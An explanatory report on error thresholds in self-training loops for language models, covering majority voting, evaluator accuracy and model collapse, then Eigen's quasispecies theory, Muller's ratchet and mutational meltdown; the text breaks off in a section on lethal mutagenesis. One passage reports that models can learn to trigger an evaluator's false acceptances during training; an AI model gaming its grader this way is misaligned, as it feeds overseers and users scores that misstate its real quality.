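# Error thresholds in self-training: when feedback loops improve models and when they degrade them

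## What is a self-generated feedback loop, and what would count as an error threshold in one?

In a self-generated feedback loop, an artificial intelligence model's own outputs, or judgements that models make, become the training signal for the next version. Most of the research concerns large language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting it piece by piece. These models first learned from text that people wrote and answers that people graded. Good human data is now scarce and expensive relative to what developers want, so models increasingly supply the exercises, the answers and the grades. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers on the subject from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% dated from 2026.

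In such a loop, a model may improve if it trains on its better answers, or repeat its mistakes more often if it trains on those. An error threshold is the value of an error rate, or of another stated quantity, at which a loop switches from improving or holding steady to degrading. The term comes from the chemist Manfred Eigen's theory of copying errors in replicating molecules.

### One round of the loop

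One pass through the loop is a round. First, the current model, called the generator, produces a batch of answers or text. An evaluator scores each item, and a selection step keeps the high-scoring items or gives them more weight. An update then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make similar items more likely. The updated model is the generator for the next round.

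*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle. Under its definition of "self", which this report uses, nobody labels or corrects the data while the loop runs, but the loop may still include a separate checking program or a second model that acts as a teacher.

The main kinds of loop differ in what happens between generating and updating:

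- Training on raw output skips the evaluation, and the new model imitates whatever the old one wrote. Research on model collapse, the loss of the original data distribution with rare cases going first, mostly studies this set-up.
- Training on filtered output keeps only what passes a check. In STaR, one of the early methods that Chen and colleagues describe, the model writes out its reasoning and trains on the reasoning that ended in a correct answer.
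- With self-made labels, the model answers the same question many times and treats its most common answer as the right one.
- Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score, and in these loops the score comes from a program or an AI judge, which may be the same model.
- In self-revision the model criticises and rewrites its own draft, and the new version becomes the next draft or the next training example.

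The evaluator can be anything that scores or filters outputs. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top, then software tests, then learned judges, and the model's own confidence at the bottom. They report that self-improvement tends to be stronger with higher-ranked evaluators, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of evaluator errors, points out that even the proof-checking language Lean certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. A proof can therefore pass when that statement is a bad translation of the original problem.

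Outside data means data or checks that the model's outputs did not influence, such as human text, the result of running a program, or a proof checker's verdict. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's confidence or from agreement among its answers, from external ones. An intrinsic signal gets worse when the model gets worse, whereas a compiler applies the same rules however good or bad the model is.

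### The loop as a map

Let e be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong. If the procedure stays the same from round to round, the next error depends only on the current one, so a single function, called a map, describes the loop as e_next = f(e). Applying the map n times gives the error after n rounds.

A fixed point is an error rate that one round leaves unchanged, so that f(e) = e. It is stable if nearby error rates move towards it and unstable if they move away. Small deviations shrink every round if the slope of f at the fixed point is between −1 and 1, and grow if the slope is above 1.

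In these terms, an error threshold is an unstable fixed point. The error falls with every round if the loop starts just below the threshold and rises if it starts just above. Some papers use a minimum quality instead. Since accuracy is 1 − e, an error threshold of 0.3 is the same as a minimum accuracy of 0.7.

In *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility*, Song and Zhu (2026) describe a feedback loop in terms of the model's capability, b. A data pipeline built around the model yields training data of quality p(b), while the model's direct output has quality l(b). Capability changes at a rate proportional to p(b) − l(b), so training has no effect where the two curves cross. If p rises faster than l at the crossing, the crossing is unstable and acts as a threshold. A model that starts above it improves at a growing pace, while one that starts below it degrades. If p rises more slowly than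 l, the crossing is stable, so improvement and degradation both stop there and the loop has no threshold. Song and Zhu assume the shapes of these curves rather than measuring them, so their theory describes what a threshold would look like but does not show which real loops have one.

Drift is change in e that comes from random sampling and has no preferred direction. Suppose the next model imitates an unfiltered sample of N answers. On average e stays the same, so every value of e is a fixed point that neither attracts nor repels. But with e = 0.40 and N = 1,000, the share of wrong answers in any one sample typically differs from 0.40 by about 0.015, and the next model starts from that share. Selection systematically favours some outputs over others, whether through a filter, a vote or a reward.

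Drift alone can do harm. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) includes a calculation in which each replacement of a model by its imitator removes on average 1/N of the remaining diversity, until a single random state survives. It also states that exact self-imitation "has no improvement direction". To improve, a loop needs selection that favours correct answers.

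### Three copies and a vote

Take three independent copies of a model, let them vote on a yes-or-no question, and train the next model to give the majority answer. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three do, which has probability e³. Adding these gives the map:

e_next = 3e² − 2e³

Setting the right-hand side equal to e gives e(2e − 1)(e − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. The slope of the map is 6e − 6e², which is 0 at the outer two points and 1.5 at e = 0.5. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are therefore stable, and the unstable one at 0.5 is the threshold.

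From a starting error of 0.40, the error falls to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and 0.101 over four rounds. With the same procedure, a starting error of 0.60 climbs to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803 and 0.899.

Test-time reinforcement learning trains language models in roughly this way, on questions that have no answer key. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case with two possible answers and finds the same boundary. The model's underlying majority is right when each attempt is correct more than half the time, and wrong when each is correct less than half the time. Extra votes do not move this boundary, but they make a wrong majority less likely when the error is below one half and more likely when it is above. At an error of 0.40, the probability of a wrong majority is 0.317 with five votes and 0.247 with eleven,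 while at an error of 0.60 it is 0.683 with five and 0.753 with eleven. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer reinforces itself in practice. It wins the vote and earns the reward, so the model gives it more often in the next attempts, which raises its share of the vote again.

Among other simplifications, the example assumes that the next model learns the vote perfectly in a single round, whereas He and colleagues note that one real training update moves the model only part of the way. This matters little, because if the error moves only a fixed fraction of the distance from e to f(e) each round, the fixed points stay where they are and the loop just needs more rounds.

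Treating e as a single number matters more, because models err more on some questions than on others and the threshold of 0.5 applies to each question separately. If a model errs 20% of the time on half of the questions and 60% of the time on the other half, its average error is 0.40, as before. Voting pushes the error towards 0 on the first half and towards 1 on the second. The average falls to 0.376 and then 0.373, rises to 0.403 and 0.450, and ends at 0.50. So a loop can start with an average error below the threshold, improve for two rounds, and still finish worse than it began. Wang and colleagues isolate the quantity responsible, the share of questions on which the model's majority answer is wrong.

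### Errors that each round adds

So far the vote has only reduced or amplified errors that were already there. Training can also introduce new ones. Suppose it spoils a share d of the votes that came out correct and repairs none of the wrong ones. The map becomes:

e_next = (1 − d)(3e² − 2e³) + d

An error of 1 is still a fixed point. The other two solve 2e² − e + d/(1 − d) = 0, which gives e = [1 ± √(1 − 8d/(1 − d))]/4. The smaller solution is stable and is a floor, since the loop cannot keep the error below it. The larger one is the threshold. At d = 0.05, the floor is about 0.06 and the threshold about 0.44. As d grows, the floor rises and the threshold falls until they meet at an error of 0.25 when d = 1/9. Above d = 1/9, neither exists, and the model degrades from any starting error below 1, even zero.

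| Share spoiled (d) | Starting error | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.335 | 0.298 | about 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.454 | 0.460 | 0.468 | 0.479 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.170 | 0.188 | 0.201 | 1 |

The model that starts at 0.45 would have improved if training had spoiled nothing. The last row is hard to judge from a few rounds. Its error rises more and more slowly until, near 0.25, a round adds less than 0.01, which could easily be mistaken for a plateau. After that the rise speeds up again.

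The idea of an error threshold is older than language models. The mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a circuit made of unreliable parts could compute reliably, and he based his answer on a gate that outputs the majority of three inputs. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts that this construction works as long as each component's error stays below a critical level. For noise that flips right to wrong and wrong to right equally often, *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) puts that level at 1/6 for two-valued signals.

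The same number, 1/6, appears in a population of agents who each adopt the majority opinion of three others. *Phase Transition of the 3-Majority Dynamics with Uniform Communication Noise* (d'Amore and Ziccardi, 2021) analyzes this process with two opinions and noise that replaces each message with a random opinion with probability p. A clear initial majority persists for a long time if p is below 1/3 and quickly disappears if p is above 1/3. A random opinion is wrong half the time, so p = 1/3 corresponds to a flip rate of 1/6.

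The error threshold and what happens above it both depend on which way the noise changes answers. If noise flips right and wrong answers with equal probability, the threshold is 1/6, and above it the model's error is 0.5, no better than guessing. The threshold falls to 1/9 if noise only turns right answers into wrong ones, and above that the error rises to 1.

### Which quantity has the threshold

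The voting example now has two thresholds, one in the starting error (0.44 when d is 0.05) and one in d, the error that each round adds (1/9). A loop's error threshold therefore means little unless we specify which variable it applies to and what else stays fixed. For a variable that describes the procedure rather than the model, such as d, the threshold is the value at which fixed points vanish or switch between stable and unstable.

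Another such variable is how well the evaluator distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. Youden's index, J, is TPR minus FPR. It equals 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Gupta and Joshi report figures for two evaluators on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was 0.896. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was 0.502.

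Suppose a filter with these rates replaces the vote, and the next model reproduces the accepted answers exactly. Its error is then

e_next = e·FPR / [e·FPR + (1 − e)·TPR]

Filtering with the language-model judge lowers a batch's error rate from 40% to 21%. The only fixed points here are error rates of 0 and 1, so the threshold is not a starting error rate but a value of J, namely J = 0. From any starting error rate between 0 and 1, the error falls if J is positive, rises if J is negative, and only drifts if J is 0. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same three regimes for a form of reinforcement learning, in which the sign of J alone determines the direction.

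That result holds when the evaluator's mistakes are random, given whether the answer is correct. It is less reassuring when the model can learn to trigger those mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that false acceptances the model learns to trigger can stall or collapse training even when they are rare at first, so a positive J measured before training does little to guarantee that training will succeed.

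The share of outside data can have a threshold too. If no votes are spoiled and a share s of the training answers comes from a correct outside source, the error becomes (1 − s)(3e² − 2e³). At s = 0.05, the threshold in the starting error rises from 0.50 to about 0.56. Above s = 1/9, that threshold disappears and the model improves from any starting error, the opposite of what happened with spoiled votes.

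Loops without a vote behave differently. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a model that repeatedly estimates a bell-shaped distribution from a growing pool of real and generated data. It proves that the estimate eventually converges on the true distribution if any fixed share of the data above zero is real, although convergence slows once generated data makes up more than half of each new batch. The difference makes sense because a wrong majority increases the error, and the outside answers have to counteract that increase, whereas the distribution estimate mainly suffers from sampling error, which a steady supply of real data eventually corrects.

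An earlier result by Bertrand and colleagues, which Turgeman and Tirer summarise, requires both a starting model close to the real data and a large enough share of that data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares of real data may not stop collapse, and that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established how little outside grounding is enough.

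## Where does the idea of an error threshold come from?

The idea of an error threshold comes from work on the origin of life, where it was part of an answer to how much information a molecule can carry if it copies itself imperfectly. Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, modelled chain molecules such as RNA, in which the order of the bases, the four kinds of unit in the chain, affects how fast the molecule replicates. Modern cells copy such chains using enzymes that keep mistakes rare. The first replicating molecules had no such enzymes, so a large share of their copies must have been faulty.

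### The master sequence and its copies

Eigen's model has one sequence, the master, that replicates faster than all others. Suppose the master has L bases and copying gets each one wrong independently with probability u. A copy then has no errors with probability Q = (1 − u)^L, called the copying fidelity. The master's superiority, s, is its replication rate divided by the average rate of the other sequences.

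Let x be the master's share of a very large population. In one generation the masters produce sx copies for every 1 − x copies that the other sequences produce, and a fraction Q of the masters' copies are exact. If we ignore the tiny chance that a faulty sequence mutates back into the master, the next share is

x_next = Qsx / (sx + 1 − x)

This map has two fixed points, x = 0 and x = (Qs − 1)/(s − 1). Its slope at zero is Qs, the number of exact copies that a rare master leaves for each copy that an average competitor leaves. If Qs is above 1, even a trace of the master grows until it reaches the second fixed point. If Qs is below 1, the second fixed point is negative, and the master dwindles to nothing even if it starts as the whole population. The condition for the master to persist is therefore

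s(1 − u)^L > 1, or L < ln(s) / −ln(1 − u), which is close to ln(s)/u when u is small.

So the threshold is a value of the error rate or the length, and the starting share makes no difference. In this respect it is like the threshold in d, the share of answers that training spoils, and unlike the majority vote's threshold of 0.5.

With s = 10 and u = 0.001, the maximum length is about 2,300 bases:

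| Length (L) | Fidelity (Q) | Qs | Master's long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 9.05 | 89% |
| 500 | 0.606 | 6.06 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 3.68 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 0.135 | 1.35 | 4% |
| 2,300 | 0.100 | 1.001 | 0.02% |
| 2,400 | 0.091 | 0.91 | 0 |

Eigen pointed out that the length limit grows only logarithmically with the master's advantage. If the master replicates 100 times as fast as its competitors rather than 10 times, the limit only doubles, from about 2,300 bases to about 4,600. Cutting the error rate to a tenth instead raises the limit tenfold, to about 23,000.

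Well before the threshold, most of the population consists of mutants. At a length of 2,000 they make up 96% of it, and the master keeps regenerating them. Eigen and Peter Schuster later named this cloud of related sequences a quasispecies (Wilke 2005, *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*). Wilke shows that quasispecies theory is mathematically equivalent to mutation–selection balance, an older idea in population genetics in which mutation keeps producing inferior types and selection keeps removing them.

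The master's share declines smoothly to zero as the population approaches the threshold, so the word "catastrophe", which biologists often use for what happens there, can mislead. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, compare the approach to walking down from mountains onto a plain. The cloud does change abruptly. Its members resemble the master below the threshold but spread over all possible sequences above it, so the population no longer holds any information about which sequence was best. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) computes the equilibrium for s = 10 at sequence lengths of 5, 10, 50 and 100, and the transition is sharper for longer sequences.

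A finite sequence has no exact error threshold, because back mutations always recreate a few copies of the master sequence and their share never reaches zero. Baake and Gabriel, in *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, therefore reserve the exact definition for infinitely long sequences in infinitely large populations. For sequences of a hundred bases or more, the difference hardly matters.

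### Eigen's paradox

Eigen concluded that copying must become more accurate as the amount of information grows, and that longer sequences need enzymes that check the copy. But the instructions for making such an enzyme take up many bases. The resulting problem, known as Eigen's paradox, is that a molecule long enough to encode these enzymes cannot be copied accurately without them.

*Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) puts the error rate without proofreading at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 per base, which limits genomes to roughly 100 to 1,000 bases. Proofreading raises this limit by lowering the error rate, u. A checking step that removes 90% of the errors multiplies the maximum length by ten, and one that removes 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The checking step uses energy every time the cell copies its genome.

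Eigen and Schuster proposed the hypercycle as a way around the paradox. In a hypercycle, several short molecules, each within the limit, form a closed ring in which each helps the next to replicate. Together they carry more information than any one of them could.

A simpler answer is that the limit may be higher than it looks, because many changes to a sequence do no harm. If a fraction n of single-base errors leave the molecule working just as well, only the remaining errors count, and the limit becomes ln(s)/[u(1 − n)]. It doubles if half of the errors are harmless. Bull and colleagues cite a study of catalytic RNA molecules that found enough harmless changes to allow an estimated genome of 7,000 to 8,000 bases at an error rate of about 0.001. That is much larger than biologists had thought possible, and perhaps enough to encode a crude copying enzyme. This makes the paradox much less severe,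 but it doesn't explain how the first molecules reached even that accuracy.

### Why the threshold depends on the landscape

Eigen's formula relies on the strong assumption that every sequence other than the master replicates at the same, lower rate. A copy with one wrong base therefore replicates no faster than a random string. Biologists describe how replication rate depends on sequence with a fitness landscape, which assigns a rate, or fitness, to every possible sequence and represents it as height. The landscape for Eigen's formula has a single peak at the master and is flat everywhere else.

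The threshold is sharp because, with that shape, selection favours exact copies over everything else but gives a copy with one error no advantage over a copy with fifty. Once exact copies fail to replace themselves, nothing keeps the rest of the population near the master.

Now suppose that each wrong base multiplies the replication rate by 1 − c, whatever the other bases are. On this multiplicative landscape, every additional error slows replication further. Selection acts on each position separately, so each position reaches its own balance between new errors and their removal. When u is well below c, about u/c of the bases are wrong at that balance.

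With c = 0.1, u = 0.001 and L = 2,400, just beyond the limit in the single-peak example, the average sequence on the multiplicative landscape has about 24 wrong bases. On the single peak the population scatters at random, and since a random base matches the master's a quarter of the time, the average sequence has about 1,800 wrong bases. Doubling the error rate on the multiplicative landscape raises the number from 24 to 48. Quality there declines in proportion to the error rate, without a sudden collapse.

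Yet only about 1 in 30 billion members of the multiplicative population is a perfect copy. If the error threshold is defined as the loss of the fittest sequence, this population would seem to have crossed it, even though its members are still 99% correct. Baake and Gabriel object to that definition for this reason. They propose looking for an abrupt change in the equilibrium instead, and by that test the multiplicative landscape has no threshold.

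In their review, whether a threshold exists depends on how errors combine. Models in which each further error does less damage than the one before can have a threshold. The single peak is the extreme case, since the first error does all the damage. In the models they survey, landscapes where errors act independently, or where each error makes the next one worse, showed no threshold, though they don't claim this as a general rule. On landscapes with many peaks, a rising error rate can produce several transitions in a row as the population loses one peak after another. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) adds that the sharp threshold may become gradual on rugged landscapes.

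Biologists have also disagreed about whether lethal mutations remove the threshold. Wilke, relying on a proof by Wagner and Krall, argued that the threshold disappears if some mutants cannot replicate, because dead mutants do not compete with the master. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that in the proof, genotypes form a single chain and each can mutate only to its neighbour, whereas a real sequence can change at any position and at several at once. When they scattered lethal sequences at random over the space of all sequences and recalculated the equilibrium, a high share of lethal mutants created a threshold on the multiplicative landscape, which otherwise has none.

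In Takeuchi and Hogeweg's simplified calculation without back mutations, lethality removes the threshold only if the viable share of sequences falls below about (f₀/f₁)/L, where f₀/f₁ is the master's replication rate relative to that of a mutant with one error and L is the sequence length. For a ratio of 10 and a length of 1,000, fewer than 1% of sequences could be viable. Takeuchi and Hogeweg make the stronger case, because their set-up is closer to how sequences mutate. But their result also depends on where the lethal mutants lie. If changes at certain positions are always lethal and changes at the rest never are, the lethal positions can be ignored and the multiplicative landscape again has no threshold.

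All this limits what Eigen's formula can explain about living things. Across many organisms, the mutation rate per base falls roughly in inverse proportion to genome size, as it would if evolution kept each species just below its threshold. Baake and Gabriel warn that this reading treats a whole genome as a single peak. That may be fair for the few positions at the active centre of an enzyme, where almost any change destroys the function, but it is doubtful for everything else. When Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005, nobody had yet demonstrated an error threshold in an experiment.

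### Survival of the flattest

A large population of random sequences can displace the master sequence, and so can another well-adapted type that replicates more slowly but is less harmed by mutation.

Bull and colleagues show how with two types. Type A leaves 3 offspring and type B leaves 2, but mutation spoils A's offspring at twice the rate of B's. If B loses a share m of its offspring, A loses 2m. Spoiled offspring of A become B, and spoiled offspring of B die. The number that decides the contest is how many offspring of its own type each parent leaves, which is 3(1 − 2m) for A and 2(1 − m) for B:

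| B's mutation loss (m) | A's offspring of its own type | B's offspring of its own type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.4 | 1.8 | A persists, with B as its mutant cloud |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Error threshold |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.4 | B displaces A |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 | Extinction threshold for B |

Between m = 0.25 and m = 0.50, the population survives without its fittest type. An error threshold depends on how the types compare with each other, while extinction depends on whether any type can still replace itself. With other numbers, the population can die out before B takes over.

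On a fitness landscape, A sits on a tall, narrow peak and B on a lower, broader one. At a low error rate, nearly all of A's descendants stay near the top, and A outcompetes B. At a high error rate, most of A's descendants fall down the steep sides, while B's stay near their summit. The average descendant of B then replicates faster than the average descendant of A, even though the best A still replicates faster than the best B, an effect biologists call survival of the flattest.

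Redundancy is one source of flatness. If many sequences produce equally good molecules, and single mutations connect those sequences, most errors move a molecule from one good version to another. Bull and colleagues find that adding sequences to such a network raises the number of offspring that stay inside it, which lowers the error rate at which the network displaces a fitter rival. They also model a genome of 40 positions on a landscape with several plateaus. As the error rate rises, the population first holds the top plateau, then drops to one with 5 to 14 mutations, and then to one with 15 to 31. It never settles on the plateau with 1 to 4 mutations, which is too narrow for its height.

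Most of the evidence comes from computer simulations. Wilke describes experiments by Comas and colleagues with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for computing time. Even in populations of 250, the flatter strain consistently beat the fitter one once the mutation rate was high enough, and population size had little effect on where the switch occurred. Wilke knew of no experiment that clearly showed the effect in real RNA viruses.

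### A threshold at mutation rates that are too low

The calculations with Eigen's formula assume an infinite population. Baake and Gabriel report that in a finite population of size N, chance lowers the single-peak error threshold by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√N. Even without an error threshold, chance can eliminate the best genotypes one after another, a process known as Muller's ratchet.

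Crosato, Spinney and Morris (2025), in *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model*, found that a finite population has a second threshold, the "fidelity catastrophe", where copying becomes too accurate. Their model has N individuals and m possible variants, one of which, the master, replicates faster than the rest.

This happens because chance affects a mixed population more than a uniform one. Each birth or death in a mixed population slightly changes the variants' shares, whereas only a mutation can change the composition of a uniform one. A variant that becomes common by luck then produces more offspring because it has more parents, and it may take over entirely. Frequent mutation breaks up such takeovers by reintroducing other variants. When mutation is rare, the population stays uniform until a new mutant happens to spread.

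The long-run distribution of the master's share changes shape at the threshold. Below the critical fidelity, the distribution has a single peak, and the share fluctuates around one typical value, much as in the infinite population. Above it, the distribution has several peaks, each at a population made up almost entirely of one variant. The population switches between these states at random and sometimes contains hardly any masters. This differs from the error catastrophe, in which mutation permanently overwhelms selection, because the master keeps its faster replication rate and can return.

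Let the ordinary variants replicate at rate a and the master at rate a + b, and let all of them die at rate w. The critical fidelity is

Q_crit = [a(m + 2N − 1) − w(m − 1)] / [b(m − 1) + 2a(m + N − 1)]

With three variants, a = 1, b = 4 and w = 0.5, this gives 0.66 for a population of 10, 0.95 for 100 and 0.995 for 1,000. In a large population with few variants, switching therefore begins only when copying is almost perfect. The ordinary error threshold sets the lower bound on fidelity, and the master reliably dominates between the two bounds.

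The window narrows as the number of variants grows. When m is much larger than N, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower is approximately 1 + [2b/(2a + b)](N/m), which approaches 1. A sequence of only 20 bases has about a trillion variants, far more than the number of members in most populations. Taken literally, the formula implies that hardly any real population can avoid both catastrophes.

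There are good reasons not to take this result literally. Population geneticists already knew that a population is nearly always uniform when mutations are very rare, so only the formula and the role of N/m are new. The result shows where extra peaks appear in the distribution, but Crosato and colleagues did not calculate how long the population spends at each peak. They note that a master sequence with a large advantage might remain dominant for an extremely long time before chance displaced it.

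Their simulations do not settle this, because they gave the master only a small advantage. With 16 variants, a population of about 1,600 and an error rate of roughly 0.003 per base, each variant's share fluctuated around its value for an infinite population. With a population of 100 and an error rate of about 0.00016, one variant after another dominated. But the simulations scaled the master's advantage with the error rate, so in the second case the master replicated only about 0.16% faster than the others, a difference easily outweighed by chance among 100 individuals. The formula matched the trend of the boundary between the two regimes but overestimated its position.

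The model also overcounts variants for most real organisms, because it treats every distinct sequence as a separate variant even though many sequences work equally well. Crosato and colleagues accept that grouping these would make the effective number of variants much smaller, and they leave open how much of the result would still hold.

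## When do errors in a lineage make further errors more likely?

In Eigen's formula, the error rate is constant, so a sequence with fifty wrong bases picks up new errors no faster than a perfect one. Errors build up only because selection fails to remove them. Errors can make further errors more likely in two ways. They can shrink the population until selection stops working, which biologists call mutational meltdown, or they can damage the machinery that does the copying, as the chemist Leslie Orgel proposed in a theory of ageing. Muller's ratchet and lethal mutagenesis involve no such feedback, but biologists often discuss them together with meltdown and sometimes confuse all of these processes with Eigen's threshold.

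### Muller's ratchet

In the earlier example of a multiplicative landscape, only about one individual in 30 billion was a perfect copy. An infinite population always contains some perfect copies, but a population of a million would probably contain none. Once they die out in an asexual population, only a mutation that exactly reverses an earlier one (a back mutation) could restore them. The second-best class then becomes the best, until chance eliminates it too. The geneticist Hermann Muller described this process in 1964, and it became known as a ratchet because it moves in only one direction.

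The standard model assumes an asexual population of constant size N and no back mutations. Each offspring receives U new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation multiplies fitness by 1 − s. Here s is the selection coefficient, the share of fitness that one mutation costs, and has nothing to do with the superiority s in Eigen's formula. At the balance between mutation and selection, the average individual carries U/s mutations, and the expected number of individuals with none is

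n₀ = N·e^(−U/s)

With s = 0.02, this gives:

| Mutations per offspring (U) | Average load (U/s) | Mutation-free individuals, N = 1,000 | Mutation-free individuals, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 6.7 | 6,700 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.05 | 45 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

In the population of 1,000 with U = 0.1, about seven members are mutation-free. If each leaves one mutation-free offspring on average, the chance that none of them leaves any in a given generation is about e^(−6.7), or 1 in 850. The class usually disappears sooner than this suggests, because it can also shrink over several generations. At U = 0.2, the population is too small to keep a mutation-free class.

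The best class can disappear because its members leave no descendants or because all their descendants carry a new mutation. In *The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations*, Lynch, Burger and colleagues (1993) use an approximation to show that the first cause is more likely when the mutation rate U is below about 0.46, and the second is more likely above that. At U = 1 and s = 0.025, even a population of 10,000 removes only about two thirds of its new mutations.

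Wilke stresses that the ratchet needs a finite population, whereas Eigen's threshold exists in an infinite one. The ratchet also works on the multiplicative landscape, which has no error threshold. Baake and Gabriel knew of no formula for its speed that holds for all values of N, U and s. But as long as the population size stays constant, the ratchet turns at a steady average rate, so earlier mutations do not speed up later ones. If back mutations are possible, they eventually stop the decline, because a sequence with more errors has more that can be reversed.

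### Mutational meltdown

*Mutation Load and the Survival of Small Populations* (Lynch and Gabriel, 1990) dropped the assumption of constant population size. In its simulations, an individual with n mutations survives to reproduce with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Each survivor leaves R offspring on average, and the environment has room for K individuals. The population stays at K while enough offspring survive. When too few survive, the population shrinks and chance has more influence on who reproduces, so harmful mutations spread more easily and shrink the population further. Lynch and Gabriel named this feedback mutational meltdown.

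Lynch and colleagues divide the path to extinction into three phases. Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, derived a formula for the length of each. One of their examples has K = 1,000, R = 2, U = 1 and s = 0.005:

- **Build-up.** The founders are free of mutations and nearly identical, so selection has little to act on and mutations accumulate quickly. After about 7 generations, the expected number of mutation-free individuals falls below one.
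- **Ratchet.** The population stays at K while it loses its best classes one after another. This continues until average survival falls to 1/R, when each parent leaves only one surviving offspring on average. That takes ln(R)/−ln(1 − s) mutations per individual, here 138. Individuals gain less than one mutation per generation in this phase, so it lasts at least 130 generations.
- **Meltdown.** The population shrinks, selection becomes ineffective, and mutations accumulate at nearly the full rate U. The population dies out after roughly √(2 ln K/(Us)) generations, here 53.

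The ratchet phase took the longest in every case that Lansch‐Justen and colleagues simulated. By the time the feedback begins, parents already leave fewer than one surviving offspring on average, so the population would die out even if mutations kept accumulating at their old pace. The feedback therefore shortens the final decline but does not cause the extinction.

Small populations die out quickly. Lynch and Gabriel simulated populations of 32 with U = 0.6 and s = 0.025, in which selection stopped only about a quarter of new mutations. Extinctions began once average survival fell below 25%, and nearly all the populations died out within the next 150 generations. Larger populations last longer, but the gain can be small. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues with U = 1, increasing K from 32 to 2,048 lengthened the time to extinction by only about half. But when U is below 0.1, they expect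 extinction time to grow in proportion to K.

Lansch‐Justen and colleagues simulated populations of 100 to 10,000 individuals and found average extinction times from about 65 to 10,000 generations. The mutation rate affected extinction time the most. In one set of runs, doubling it cut the extinction time by slightly more than half. Populations with the same settings died out at similar times.

Mutations of intermediate severity drive a lineage to extinction fastest. Mild mutations do little damage, and severe ones usually kill their carriers before the mutations can spread. Lynch and colleagues estimate that the most dangerous mutations reduce fitness by about 10% or less in most cases. A repair system can therefore shorten a lineage's life if it turns severe mutations into moderate ones.

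This idea may explain how mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have lasted about a billion years even though their genomes have lost the genes for proofreading enzymes. Some mitochondrial mutations increase the chemical stress that causes further mutations. In this hypothesis, this runaway damage protects the lineage because badly damaged mitochondria or their hosts die before they can pass the errors on.

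None of these extinction models includes beneficial mutations. A model that includes them can have a critical population size, an unstable fixed point at which gains from beneficial mutations exactly offset losses from harmful ones. Below that size, falling fitness shrinks the population, and the smaller population loses more fitness. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* (Mawass, Matheson and colleagues, 2026) calculated a critical size of 3,666 for a sexual population with 100 harmful mutations for every beneficial one.

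A shrinking population also produces fewer beneficial mutations, which Mawass and colleagues call mutational drought. When a population near the critical size shrank, the drop in gains from beneficial mutations was 85% as large as the rise in losses from harmful ones. When environmental change also lowered fitness by 10% over about 6,000 generations, the critical size rose to 4,656 and drought did more damage than mutational meltdown.

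Direct evidence of meltdown is limited. In *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* (2010), researchers repeatedly reduced lines of a single-celled organism to very small numbers. The lines died out at a rate of 1.25 per reduction, compared with 0.01 and 0.06 in earlier experiments with yeast and bacteria. The researchers thought ordinary mutations alone were unlikely to explain such rapid extinction and suspected that the organism was gaining and losing whole chromosomes. In *Two sides of the same coin* (2017), Matuszewski, Ormond and colleagues note that several papers claiming to study meltdown never observed an extinction.

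Lynch and Gabriel estimated that only extremely large asexual lineages should survive more than 10,000 to 100,000 generations. Most known asexual animals are indeed evolutionarily young, but Baake and Gabriel point to bdelloid rotifers, tiny aquatic animals that have reproduced asexually for far longer.

### Lethal mutagenesis

A high mutation rate can also wipe out a population without a ratchet or any feedback. In *Theory of lethal mutagenesis for viruses* (2007), Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke explain that a virus population will die out if every type of virus in it leaves, on average, fewer than one offspring that infects a new cell.

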